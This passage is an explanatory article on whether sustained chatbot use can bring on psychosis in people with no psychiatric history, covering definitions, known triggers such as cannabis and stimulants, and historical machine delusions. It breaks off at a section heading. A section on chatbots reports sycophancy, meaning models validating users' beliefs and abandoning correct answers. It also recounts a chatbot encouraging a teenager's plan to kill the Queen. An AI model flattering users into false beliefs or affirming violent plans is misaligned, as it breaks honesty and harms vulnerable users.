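# Can sustained chatbot use bring on psychosis in people with no psychiatric history?

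## What do "psychosis", "precipitate" and "no psychiatric history" mean here?

AI-associated psychosis, popularly called "AI psychosis", is psychosis that begins or worsens during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. No diagnostic manual lists it. Since 2023, psychiatrists, journalists and users have described people who talked with a chatbot such as ChatGPT for weeks, often late into the night, and came to believe that it was conscious, that it loved them, or that the two of them had uncovered a hidden truth about the world. Some of these people had never been mentally ill, as far as anyone knew. People disagree about whether the chatbot brought on these episodes or only worsened or shaped something already under way, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

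### The clinical terms

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. It can result from schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs or brain disease, among other causes. About 3 per cent of people in the United States experience it at some point. A man who hears his neighbours plotting in a flat that has been empty for a year, and has barricaded his door against them, is psychotic whatever the cause. Hudon and Stip (2025) note in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* that the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, requires only one or more of delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech.

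A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with conviction despite clear contrary evidence, and that others in the person's culture do not share. A woman has a delusion if she is certain that a newsreader sends her coded instructions and takes the newsreader's denial as more code. A belief in astrology is not a delusion, because plenty of other people share it. An amateur who thinks he has overturned physics is not deluded if he gives up the idea once a physicist shows him the error. Psychiatrists also recognize overvalued ideas, which fall between mistakes and delusions because they take over a person's life but still leave some room for doubt. Some of the reported chatbot cases may involve overvalued ideas.

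The prodrome is the weeks to years of milder symptoms that often come before a first episode. For example, a student might spend a winter sleeping badly, stop seeing friends and start to suspect that remarks on the bus are aimed at him, though he can still dismiss the idea. First-episode psychosis is the first time the symptoms reach clinical severity, as when the student becomes sure by spring that the remarks are about him and his parents take him to hospital. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that the prodrome of many schizophrenia-type disorders falls in adolescence and early adulthood, which is also when people use generative AI most. Some young people will therefore be using chatbots heavily when a first episode begins, even if the chatbot plays no part in causing it.

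Mania and brief psychotic disorder also come up often in the reported cases. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, with little need for sleep, and it can include psychotic symptoms. For example, a shopkeeper with mania might sleep two hours a night for a week, spend recklessly, and believe that God has appointed her to end poverty. Brief psychotic disorder lasts at least a day and less than a month, and the person then recovers fully. An example would be a traveller who, after a bereavement and several sleepless nights, believes that the hotel staff are poisoning him, but two weeks later is back at work and no longer believes it.

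### What a chatbot is, and why it tends to agree

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical system that its developers train on vast amounts of text. When a user types something, the model builds a fluent reply by repeatedly calculating the most likely next word, as the news site PsyPost explains. It works from the conversation so far, including the user's own ideas and phrases. After the initial training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts it towards the kind they rated highly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate. Training on such ratings produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the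 facts support. Even on mathematics and medical questions, models in a 2025 test abandoned a correct answer to fit a user's wrong one about 15 per cent of the time.

### Liability, trigger and upkeep

Vulnerability is a person's lasting susceptibility to psychosis, from genes, development or experience. A precipitant is an event or exposure that sets off an episode at a given time. Hudon and Stip build on the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, psychosis emerges when stress exceeds what a person can adapt to, given their vulnerability. Suppose two men lose their jobs in the same week and both stop sleeping. One, whose mother has schizophrenia, becomes psychotic, while the other is miserable but not psychotic. The first man's inheritance made him vulnerable, and losing his job and sleep set off the episode. If he then shuts himself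 in his flat, where nobody will contradict him, the isolation prolongs it.

A chatbot could trigger an episode of psychosis, prolong one, or do both. It is available all night, so users can lose sleep, and it can take the place of friends who would have disagreed with them. A chatbot precipitated an episode if the person would not have become psychotic at that time without it.

Suppose the same student had spent that winter talking to a chatbot and become convinced that it was conscious and had chosen him. The chatbot precipitated his episode if, without it, he would have stayed well for life or fallen ill only later, such as after a break-up two years on. If he would have gone into hospital that same spring anyway, with a delusion about the bus, then the chatbot supplied the subject of the delusion but did not cause the episode. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot,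 so for one person the answer is always an inference from the order of events, the other triggers present and what happened when the conversations stopped. Researchers can do better with groups, by comparing similar people who did and did not use chatbots.

The counterfactual also doesn't distinguish between the ways a chatbot could bring on psychosis. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that people who seem to fall ill through AI have often been staying up all night and isolating themselves, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. A chatbot that keeps a person awake until he becomes psychotic has precipitated the episode, and so has one that talks him into a delusion. But an online game might also have kept him awake with the same result, so evidence that the chatbot made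 a difference doesn't show that the conversation itself was responsible.

### How much "no psychiatric history" rules out

Writers use "no psychiatric history" to mean at least four different things, each stricter than the one before.

| What "no history" may mean | How anyone could know | Which claim needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier psychosis | Medical records and an interview | The episode was a first one and not a relapse |
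| No diagnosis of any kind | The same, though many troubled people never see a doctor | The danger extends to people whom no clinic had reason to watch |
| No family history or drug use either | Careful questions to patient and relatives, and a drug test | The chatbot, and not one of these better-known causes, set the episode off |
| No hidden vulnerability | Nobody can observe this | A chatbot can make someone psychotic who had no liability at all |

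A case that looks strong by the loosest standard can look weak by a stricter one. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, described a patient with no earlier psychosis or mania, but she had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and two possible triggers besides the chatbot, a prescribed stimulant and lost sleep. Press accounts are even harder to grade because, as Torous warns, they may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London, who have collected such accounts, consider it impossible at present to determine which of the people in them already had risk factors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

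A person in an unnoticed prodrome can meet even the third standard. The student had no diagnosis, took no drugs and had no ill relatives, but by midwinter he was already becoming ill. A clean medical record is therefore not enough to show that heavy chatbot use came before the symptoms. That claim needs evidence about the months before the use began. Claims about how common the problem is require less evidence about each person, but researchers must apply the same standard to chatbot users and the comparison group.

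No study can meet the strictest standard, that the person had no vulnerability at all, because on the stress-vulnerability model anyone who becomes psychotic must have been vulnerable to some degree. A critic can therefore attribute every case to a hidden vulnerability, and no case could prove the critic wrong. But the causal question doesn't require that standard. If someone with a hidden vulnerability has an episode and would never have had one without a chatbot, the chatbot precipitated it, just as a peanut sets off a reaction in someone with a peanut allergy.

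### Four roles for the chatbot

Torous, with the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux, has proposed sorting cases by what the chatbot did. As a catalyst, it sets off psychotic symptoms in someone with no previous psychotic illness. As an amplifier, it strengthens existing symptoms. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing an established illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps her up at night and away from other people. As a co-author, it helps build the delusional story, sometimes until the person acts on it. For example, in 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had affirmed his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan. As an object, the chatbot is what the delusion is about, as when a person developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural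 powers. Torous says that person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

One chatbot can fill several of these roles for the same user. Only "catalyst" makes a claim about why the episode began, and it is less clearly defined than the list suggests. Torous first defines it by the absence of previous psychotic illness, the loosest meaning of "no history", but his example is a person who "was not likely to develop the illness", which is far stricter and much harder to establish. "Amplifier" is also used in two ways. Torous applies it to patients with a documented history, whereas *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* applies it to the strengthening of prodromal symptoms. The student whose prodrome went unnoticed would therefore be a catalyst case under Torous's first definition and an amplifier case under the paper's. The paper's usage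 suits the causal question better, because if the user had any symptoms before the chatbot, it amplified them, whether or not a doctor had recorded them.

Torous thinks true catalyst cases are very rare, partly because he never saw the wave of patients that the news led him to expect at his clinic. This is one clinician's impression, but *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center that also show the problem to be rare overall, though most common among patients in a first episode. Catalyst cases would have to appear in this group, but so would young people who were already falling ill and made the chatbot the object of a delusion.

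### From an editorial to a popular name

The idea predates the name. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked, in the title of an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, whether generative AI chatbots would generate delusions in individuals prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, the editorial grew out of a gut feeling he had while trying ChatGPT. He argued that the exchange is so lifelike that users easily feel there is a person at the other end while knowing there is none, and that this cognitive dissonance might feed delusions. Users also can't see how the program works, which he thought left further room for suspicion. He had no verified cases, only imagined examples, and Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the warning sounded speculative at the time.

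Østergaard's hypothesis concerned people already prone to psychosis, not whether chatbots could make other people ill. Users and relatives then began writing to him with stories that seemed to support it, and by mid-2025 newspapers were reporting such stories under the label "AI psychosis". Østergaard has since said that he is "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

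### Is "psychosis" the right word?

Morrin and colleagues examined 17 reported cases and found clear signs of delusions. Morrin told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that the cases showed none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would point to a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues, Morrin among them, later compared the reported cases with the full list of psychotic symptoms and found a similar pattern. Hallucinations were rare and appeared mostly alongside lost sleep and escalating chatbot use. Patients withdrew from other people but were intensely sociable with the chatbot. They willingly handed their decisions over to it, rather than feeling that an outside force controlled their minds, as some people with schizophrenia do.

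For this reason some researchers prefer narrower names. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) use "AI-associated delusions" in *Characterizing the spiral*. Others use the broader "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation", which is meant to cover everything from a slight shift in outlook to outright illness. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, choose "AI-induced psychosis" and read the evidence quite differently. They see bizarre delusions, dramatic changes in behaviour and social withdrawal, and place the cases nearer to schizophrenia than to delusional disorder, in which a person holds a delusion but often carries on with daily life. Yet they took their delusional themes from press reports that Morrin and colleagues had compiled. Such reports are too thin to settle how ill the people were, since careful readers can disagree this much about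 them.

Delusions alone are enough for psychosis under the manual's rule, so the term "psychosis" is not wrong, despite the objection to it, though it may lead lay readers to imagine voices. "Induced" is harder to defend, because Tong and colleagues prefer it for its precision about cause but then explain that they do not mean it causally. "Associated" is a better term because it does not imply a cause.

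### Does it need a diagnosis of its own?

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that the chatbot cases are familiar illness in a new setting, because people with psychosis have always worked the media of their day into their delusions. But they grant that a medium able to reply may raise the risk. Hudon and Stip likewise use the name only as a description. Psychiatrists already record what precipitated an episode and can record a chatbot there, and the international classification, the ICD-11, has a category for acute and transient psychosis. Tong and colleagues favour a name but suspect that it covers several things: primary psychotic illness with AI as its theme, psychosis that AI-related stress set off in vulnerable people, overvalued ideas that fall short of psychosis, and mood disorders with delusions about AI. A single diagnosis would lump these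 together. It might also change what it describes, since people could learn the label online or from a chatbot and interpret their own experience through it.

Au Yeung and colleagues present the opposing case, for recognising chatbot-related psychosis as a separate condition, but don't finally commit to it. Doctors start asking about a condition once it is recognised, as happened with problem gaming after the diagnostic manuals included it. Agreed criteria would let researchers count cases and regulators log them, as they do the side effects of medicines. Another argument is that a chatbot can help develop a delusion, whereas a radio can only feature in one. The nearest older parallel is *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share one delusion.

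Most of these benefits would follow from a shared research definition and a routine question about chatbot use, neither of which requires recognizing a new disease. The argument from the nature of the illness is more serious, but it concerns how a delusion grows, and a delusion can grow in a new way during an episode that would have happened anyway. Psychiatry already has substance-induced psychotic disorder, a diagnosis that names an outside agent as the cause. To use it, a clinician must show that the symptoms began during or soon after use of the substance or withdrawal from it, that the substance can produce such symptoms, and that no independent psychotic illness explains them better. A diagnosis of chatbot-induced psychosis would have to meet the same conditions.

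## What is known to set off a first psychotic episode?

Researchers have studied for decades whether drugs, bereavement and other exposures can produce psychotic symptoms, but whether a chatbot can do so remains unsettled. A precipitant, in the strict sense, must act within hours, days or at most a few months. Most exposures that raise the risk of psychosis are not precipitants. Childhood trauma, for example, may leave a person liable to psychosis for life without determining when an episode begins, or whether one ever does.

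### Risks that build over years

Oliver, Chesney and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring causal mechanisms of psychosis risk*, compared 25 factors using umbrella reviews, which gather earlier meta-analyses and grade them on a common scale. They also checked how well each link held up in prospective studies alone, which record the exposure before anyone falls ill and so don't depend on patients' memories. An odds ratio of 3 here means that the odds of having had the exposure are three times as high among people with psychosis as among people without it.

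| Exposure | Odds ratio | Evidence from prospective studies alone | Rough time over which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis use | 3.90 | At least suggestive | Months to years, occasionally hours |
| Stressful life events | 3.11 | No studies to pool | Weeks to months |
| Childhood trauma | 2.87 | Weak | Years to decades |
| Migrating to another country | 2.19 | Weak | Years |
| Social withdrawal in childhood | 2.01 | Weak | Years |
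| Having parents who migrated | 1.68 | Weak | From birth |

The children of migrants also have a raised risk of psychosis, even though they didn't migrate themselves, so the move alone can't explain the link with migration. Where people live seems to matter. For members of an ethnic minority, the odds ratio is 3.71 in areas where few neighbours share their background and 2.11 in areas where many do. Exclusion or a lack of allies may therefore contribute to the risk over years.

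Isolation is harder to interpret. Oliver and colleagues treat childhood withdrawal mainly as an outward sign of altered brain development, not as a cause of psychosis. In adults, withdrawal is a common early symptom that appears before psychosis does. If a man stops seeing his friends in March and is psychotic by May, he may have lost a protection against false beliefs, or he may already have been falling ill when he withdrew.

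Stressful life events can act faster. Beards, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder*, interviewed 253 people with a first episode and 301 other residents of the same part of London. They found that 48.6 per cent of the patients had been through a seriously threatening event in the year before onset, compared with 21.5 per cent of the controls. The odds ratio was 3.52 after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and social class. Two events were linked to a higher risk than one. The link was strongest for intrusive events, in which someone tries to control or harm the person, such as a physical attack (odds ratio 6.58).

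But a person who is becoming paranoid may quarrel with his employer and lose his job, in which case the illness caused the event. Beards and colleagues therefore looked separately at events that a developing psychosis could not have caused, such as the death of a relative. The odds ratio stayed close to 3, but just 12 patients had experienced only events of this kind, and the margin of error ran from no effect to nine times the odds. *Life events and psychosis*, a case-control study in India, Nigeria and Trinidad, found no clear overall link (odds ratio 1.19). Early studies suggested that events cluster in the three weeks before onset, but later work failed to replicate this, according to *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability*. Life events probably do precipitate some episodes, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the odds ratio of 3 alone.

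### Triggers that act within days

The evidence is strongest for amphetamines. *Violent offences of methamphetamine users and dilemmas of forensic psychiatric assessment* describes early experiments in which researchers induced psychotic episodes by injecting volunteers with dextroamphetamine, and later experiments that also induced them in some healthy people. The experimenters decided who received the drug and when, so a developing illness can't account for the result. The risk also rises with more frequent use. In a study of 276 people dependent on methamphetamine, the odds of psychotic symptoms were 4.0 times as high in months with up to 15 days of use as in months of abstinence, and 11.2 times as high in months with more than 15 days.

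Prescribed stimulants carry a much smaller absolute risk, which depends on the drug. *Risk of Incident Psychosis and Mania With Prescription Amphetamines* (Moran et al., 2024) compared 1,374 patients who had a first episode of psychosis or mania with 2,748 patients hospitalised for the first time for other psychiatric reasons. Taking a prescribed amphetamine in the past month was associated with 2.68 times the odds of psychosis or mania, rising to 5.28 times above 30 milligrams of dextroamphetamine a day. The study found no increased risk with methylphenidate, the other main stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An earlier study by Moran's team, summarised in *Amphetamines: a current epidemic*, found new psychosis in about 1 in 470 young patients on amphetamines and 1 in 1,050 on methylphenidate.

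Harvard Gazette's *High doses of Adderall may increase psychosis risk* (2024) reports that 81 per cent of the cases could have been avoided without the high dose. This figure follows from the odds ratio of 5.28 (4.28 ÷ 5.28), but it holds only if the drug caused the whole difference. Doctors may give higher doses to patients who are already more troubled. In *Risk of Newly Diagnosed Psychotic Symptoms in Youth Receiving Medications for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, the rate of new psychotic symptoms was 1.6 times as high on amphetamines and 2.0 times as high on atomoxetine, which is not a stimulant. Some of the excess may therefore reflect who gets which drug. In a chatbot case, it isn't enough to know that the person was taking a stimulant, because the drug and dose affect how plausible it is that the medication caused the psychosis.

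Steroid medicines such as prednisone can also bring on psychosis or mania, usually within the first two weeks of treatment. The Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program reported in 1972 that psychiatric reactions, not all of them psychotic, occurred in 1.3 per cent of hospital patients taking 40 milligrams a day or less and in 18.4 per cent of those taking more than 80.

Sleep loss is the fast trigger most relevant to people who talk to a chatbot through the night. In 2018, Flavie Waters and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of prolonged wakefulness. Distorted perception and anxiety began within one or two days, followed by complex hallucinations, and delusions appeared after about three days. Normal sleep cleared the symptoms in many people, though not all. Few chatbot users stay awake for three days, but smaller losses of sleep seem to matter too. Daniel Freeman and colleagues randomly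 assigned 3,755 students with insomnia to online sleep therapy or usual care. In 2017 they reported that the therapy group had small reductions in paranoia and hallucinations, though these were mild experiences and not first episodes. Sleeplessness can also be the first sign of mania, so a week of short nights before an episode may be a cause, a symptom or both.

Childbirth is unusual among triggers of psychosis because it has an exact date that the illness can't have influenced. Psychosis follows roughly one or two births in every thousand, mostly within two weeks. Robert Kendell and colleagues found in 1987 that a woman's risk of admission with psychosis was about 20 times higher in the month after giving birth than before pregnancy. Women with bipolar disorder are at especially high risk, but many of those who fall ill have no psychiatric history, and their vulnerability becomes apparent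 only after the birth.

### Why one person tips and another doesn't

In the stress-vulnerability model, a psychotic episode begins when a person's vulnerability and current stress together reach a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 100 points. One woman starts at 90, because of her genes and a violent childhood, and another starts at 60. Each loses her mother, which adds 15 points. The first woman reaches 105 and becomes psychotic, while the second reaches 75 and grieves without losing touch with reality. But if the second woman has also smoked strong cannabis for years (20 points) and now sleeps three hours a night (10 points), she too reaches 105. When the stress passes, both women return to their starting levels, but the first needs only 10 more points to fall ill again.

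The points are invented, but liability does vary widely between people. According to Oliver and colleagues, 22 per cent of people who meet the clinical criteria for high risk, usually because they have mild psychotic symptoms, develop a psychotic disorder within two years. In the general population the figure is 0.43 per cent.

Suppose a threatening event multiplies everyone's odds of psychosis by 3.5, about the London figure. Among 1,000 ordinary people, the number who fall ill would rise from 2 to about 7. Among 1,000 high-risk people, it would rise from 200 to about 470. The event is far more dangerous for someone in the high-risk group. But if only one person in a hundred belongs to that group and the event strikes everyone, then out of 100,000 people it causes about 490 extra cases in the ordinary majority and 270 in the high-risk minority. A trigger can therefore cause most of its cases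 among people no clinic had reason to monitor.

### How cannabis came to be accepted

The evidence linking cannabis to psychosis began with cohort studies, which follow people from before they fall ill. Sven Andréasson and colleagues followed about 45,000 Swedish conscripts for 15 years and reported in 1987 that those who had used cannabis more than 50 times by the time they enlisted were six times as likely to develop schizophrenia as those who had never used it. The difference shrank considerably but remained after the researchers adjusted for social background and existing psychiatric problems.

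If cannabis causes psychosis, heavier use should raise the risk more. *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder* compared first-episode patients with people from the same populations. Compared with never using cannabis, daily use of low-potency cannabis had an odds ratio of 2.2 for psychotic disorder, and daily use of high-potency cannabis (at least 10 per cent THC, the intoxicating compound) had an odds ratio of 4.8. Use less than once a week showed no link with psychotic disorder, according to the review *Cannabis, cannabinoids and health*, although a high dose can set off an acute psychosis in someone who has never tried the drug before. Most of the evidence, though, concerns heavy use over a long time. The effect of potency alone is less certain. Among 1,087 young users in *Association of High-Potency Cannabis Use With Mental Health and Substance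 Use in Adolescence*, those who used stronger cannabis had slightly more psychotic experiences, but the difference shrank once the researchers adjusted for how often people smoked.

A dose-response pattern can't rule out reverse causation, because people with worse early symptoms might smoke more cannabis to calm themselves. *Cannabis Use, Cannabis Use Disorder, and Comorbid Psychiatric Illness* reports that studies that looked for reverse causation either ruled it out or found influence in both directions.

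Genetic studies offer another way to test whether cannabis use causes psychosis. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers use gene variants that make people more prone to cannabis use disorder, in which a person keeps using the drug despite the harm it does. People inherit these variants at conception, so a developing psychosis can't have caused them. If the disorder causes psychosis, carriers should develop psychosis more often. *Cannabis and Psychosis* (Underwood and Hall, 2026) reviews results of this kind and describes causation in both directions, with cannabis use disorder affecting schizophrenia more strongly than the reverse. The method assumes that the variants affect psychosis only through cannabis, which is open to doubt. *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking* cites a genetic correlation of 0.37 between schizophrenia and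 cannabis use disorder, so some of the same genes may raise the risk of both.

Shared genes don't seem to explain the whole link, though. In *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, the association remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's measured genetic risk of schizophrenia. They also found little sign that cannabis multiplied the odds of psychosis more for people at high genetic risk than for others. Even if the multiplier is the same, cannabis adds much more risk for people whose starting risk is high.

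Sceptics reply that the link isn't specific enough. *Unhealthy behaviors associated with mental health disorders* points out that tobacco is associated with psychosis at least as strongly as cannabis is, and that cannabis is also associated with depression. Both habits might simply be more common among people who have had hard lives. In one study it cites, less-than-daily cannabis use was linked to psychosis only in people who had suffered abuse as children. The objection explains some of the association, but it fits poorly with the rise in risk with dose, the genetic results and the drug's immediate effects. Heavy cannabis use very probably brings on psychosis in some people who would otherwise have stayed well. How many is still in dispute, and the pooled odds ratio of 3.90 probably overstates the drug's own effect.

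### Six tests for a new trigger

The argument over cannabis, with some help from the amphetamine experiments, yields tests that any proposed trigger should face:

1. The exposure comes before the earliest symptoms, including prodromal ones, and not just before the first hospital visit.
2. People who fall ill have had more of it than similar people who stay well.
3. The risk rises with the amount, which for a chatbot might mean hours a day or weeks of use.
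4. The link holds where illness could not have produced the exposure, as when a relative dies or an experimenter assigns the exposure at random.
5. The link survives once researchers allow for whatever usually comes with the exposure. For cannabis that means tobacco and trauma, and for chatbots lost sleep, isolation and drugs.
6. Symptoms ease when the exposure stops and return when it resumes, at a speed that fits the supposed mechanism.

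A single case history can address only the order of events, some of the rival explanations and what happened when the exposure stopped. The other tests need groups of people, so it would be unreasonable to treat a striking sequence of events in one person as proof. It would also be unreasonable to demand that the evidence on chatbots pass all six tests before anyone takes precautions, because the evidence on cannabis still doesn't clearly pass them all after nearly forty years of research.

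### How unusual is a first episode without a history?

Many accounts of AI-associated psychosis stress that the person had never seen a psychiatrist, which is common in first episodes generally. Pelizza, Catalano and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric antecedents in young patients with first episode psychosis*, studied 489 patients aged 12 to 35 in Parma, Italy, and found that 285 (58 per cent) had no earlier contact with specialist mental health services. *Prevalence and predictors of healthcare use for psychiatric disorders at 9 years*, which covers 7,733 people across Sweden, found that between 37 and 55 per cent had received no other specialist psychiatric care in the previous three years, depending on how they later fared.

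Even services that look for early signs of psychosis miss most people who go on to develop it. In *Only a Small Proportion of Patients With First Episode Psychosis*, Ajnakina, Morgan and colleagues (2018) found that clinics for people at high risk had seen 14 of 338 young London patients before they became psychotic.

People with no psychiatric record may still have had symptoms. Pelizza and colleagues cite a United States registry study in which about 76 per cent of people with a first episode of schizophrenia had had a prodrome. In their own sample, the patients without earlier contact had been openly psychotic for an average of eight months before they received antipsychotic medicine. Someone could easily start using a chatbot during those months and still have no psychiatric record when they reach hospital.

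The absence of a family history adds little to the case that a chatbot caused a psychotic episode, because most people who develop psychosis have no close relative with it. In the London study by Beards and colleagues, 86 per cent of the patients with family data had no parent, sibling or child with psychosis, compared with 94 per cent of the controls. Cases without a history are evidence that chatbots contribute to psychosis only if they make up a larger share of first episodes among heavy users than among other people.

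### What happens after a brief episode

Some of the reported chatbot users recovered within days or weeks of stopping, but a quick recovery doesn't show that the chatbot caused the episode or that the person is otherwise healthy. *Clinical outcomes in brief psychotic episodes* (Provenzani, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies of 15,729 people whose psychosis had been short, whether or not stress had set it off. Psychosis had returned in 25 per cent of them after one year and in 33 per cent after three years or more. The rest had no known recurrence, though some may have relapsed after the follow-up ended. People with rapidly changing symptoms that didn't resemble schizophrenia did better, with 21 per cent relapsing over about four years.

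He and Wang (2026), in *Diagnostic stability and long-term outcomes of acute and transient psychotic disorders*, report worse outcomes. Their pooled relapse rate was 43 per cent, from only five studies, and 39 per cent of patients later received a diagnosis in the schizophrenia group, compared with 19 per cent in the earlier review. These figures are uncertain because the review drew on fewer studies, several of which involved hospital inpatients, and results varied widely.

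Brief psychosis often resolves and doesn't return, even when no chatbot was involved. If a user recovers two weeks after deleting the app, the deletion may have helped, but so may sleep or medicine, or the episode may have ended on its own. A later relapse without chatbot use would suggest a continuing vulnerability, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot played no part in the first episode. Between a fifth and two fifths of people with brief psychosis are later diagnosed with a disorder in the schizophrenia group, so a doctor who attributes a first episode to a chatbot and ends follow-up could miss the start of a lasting illness.

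### Can words or company alone do it?

Most of the fast triggers act directly on the body. A chatbot supplies only words, so it is most comparable to social and mental exposures.

Some evidence suggests that hostile social contact can help set off a first episode. Beards and colleagues found the highest odds ratios for events in which another person had intruded on or threatened the patient. They also cite a study of about 2,000 twins in which bullying and maltreatment, but not accidents, were associated with mild psychotic experiences at age 12. These experiences are frightening and often include physical violence. A chatbot that praises its user does something close to the opposite, so if it can set off psychosis, it probably does so through a different mechanism.

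Intensive meditation is a closer match to sustained chatbot use, because meditators spend many hours a day on inner experience with little from outside to contradict them. *I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 68 Western practitioners of Buddhist meditation, all chosen because the practice had caused them difficulties. Thirty-three described ideas resembling delusions, most often a belief that they had gained special knowledge. Of these 33, 23 had no psychiatric history, and such a history was no more common among the 33 than among the other meditators. Many of the ideas were mild or passing, but nine people received antipsychotics and four went into hospital. One woman, who had suffered sexual abuse but had no history of mental illness, took up meditation at 32 and later received a psychiatric diagnosis.

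The sample can't show how often this happens, because the researchers sought out people who had had problems. Case reports have a similar weakness. *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat* describes seven patients, six of them without a psychiatric history, who developed psychosis, mania or a feeling of unreality after meditating. Because the series includes only people who had meditated, it can't show whether meditators fall ill more often than others. The patients also fell ill anywhere from one week to two years after starting meditation, too wide a range for a single fast trigger. *Meditation-Induced Psychosis* (Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma, 2021) offers better evidence, of a kind that is rare in this field. It describes a man who became psychotic after meditating, recovered, and became psychotic again after meditating years later.

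The label "no history" is as unreliable in meditation cases as it is in chatbot cases. Galvao de Oliveira (2025), in *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation*, describes a "previously healthy" woman who began to see demonic faces three days into a silent retreat, but she had had a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier. Another patient, in *Meditation: A Double-Edged Sword*, had a mother and an uncle with psychosis and had begun spending most of her time alone in one room.

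There is no good evidence that any purely verbal exposure triggers a first episode, apart from the rare delusions that pass between two people in a close relationship. Even meditation is rarely the only exposure, since retreats often combine it with silence, solitude and little sleep. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare people who meditate intensively but sleep and socialise as usual with people who keep the silence and short nights without meditating. None of these studies compared such groups.

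## Did earlier technologies cause psychosis, or only supply its content?

People had delusions about machines long before machines could hold a conversation. Psychiatrists usually interpret these as old kinds of delusion with new subject matter. They call an influence pathoplastic if it shapes the symptoms of an illness, and pathogenic if it produces the illness. Suppose a man develops schizophrenia and feels that someone is putting thoughts into his head. In 1700 he might have blamed the Devil, in 1930 a radio transmitter and in 2010 a microchip. He takes the explanation from his surroundings, but he would have fallen ill in any of those years. If chatbots are only pathoplastic, they affect what some delusions are about but don't cause psychosis.

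### From the air loom to the influencing machine

The earliest detailed case is that of James Tilly Matthews, a tea broker who entered the Bethlem asylum in London in January 1797. *Illustrations of Madness* (1810), by the asylum's apothecary, John Haslam, describes Matthews's belief that a gang of seven in a room near London Wall was attacking him with an "air loom", a machine that ran on gases and magnetic fluid. Matthews believed the gang could use it to lock his tongue, force his face into a laugh, keep one idea floating in his mind for hours and talk to him silently in "brain-sayings". He drew the machine in detail, including its keys and levers. Yet in 1809 two doctors who had each visited him several times swore that he was sane.

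He took the parts from the science of his day. The historian Mike Jay, in *James Tilly Matthews and the Air Loom*, traces them to the new chemistry of gases and to mesmerism, whose practitioners claimed to influence people through an invisible magnetic fluid. But nobody had built an air loom, so using one can't have made Matthews ill. His strange beliefs also came before his idea of the machine. He had tried to make peace between Britain and revolutionary France, and the French had locked him up for three years. According to Jay, his writings from before Bethlem are full of bizarre plots, but the air loom had not yet taken shape.

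Mesmerism may have helped cause Matthews's delusion as well as supplying some of its content. In a French prison in 1795, a fellow inmate asked him whether he knew "the art of talking with your brains" and said it worked by means of a magnet. Jay suggests that the inmate may then have mesmerised Matthews, and that the experience planted the idea of outside control. No record confirms this, and three years of captivity during the Terror seem a likelier trigger.

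Similar machines appear in later cases. Jay mentions in *The Art of Mind Control* that the playwright August Strindberg believed an electrical machine under his bed controlled his dreams. Jacob Mohr, a patient in Heidelberg around 1910, drew black boxes that gave off electric currents and hypnotic rays. *Psycho Machine* places the air loom at the start of this shift toward machines, when older delusions about magic and religion were becoming less prominent.

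The Viennese psychoanalyst Victor Tausk gave such devices their current name, "influencing machines". In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*, Tausk (1919) described patients who believed that enemies, often their own former doctors, were working on them with a machine of cranks, wires and batteries. Patients who saw pictures on the wall generally believed the machine was a magic lantern or a film projector. Tausk argued that the belief in a machine came last. A patient first felt that his body or thoughts had changed, then concluded that someone was causing the change, and only then, in some cases, worked out a device that could do it. Many patients had the same sensations but blamed telepathy. One man who felt electric currents running down his legs was proud of producing them himself. Tausk pieced the sequence together from patients at different stages and never followed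 one patient through all of it, so the order is partly an inference, though it fits what Jay reports of Matthews.

### What hospital records can and can't show

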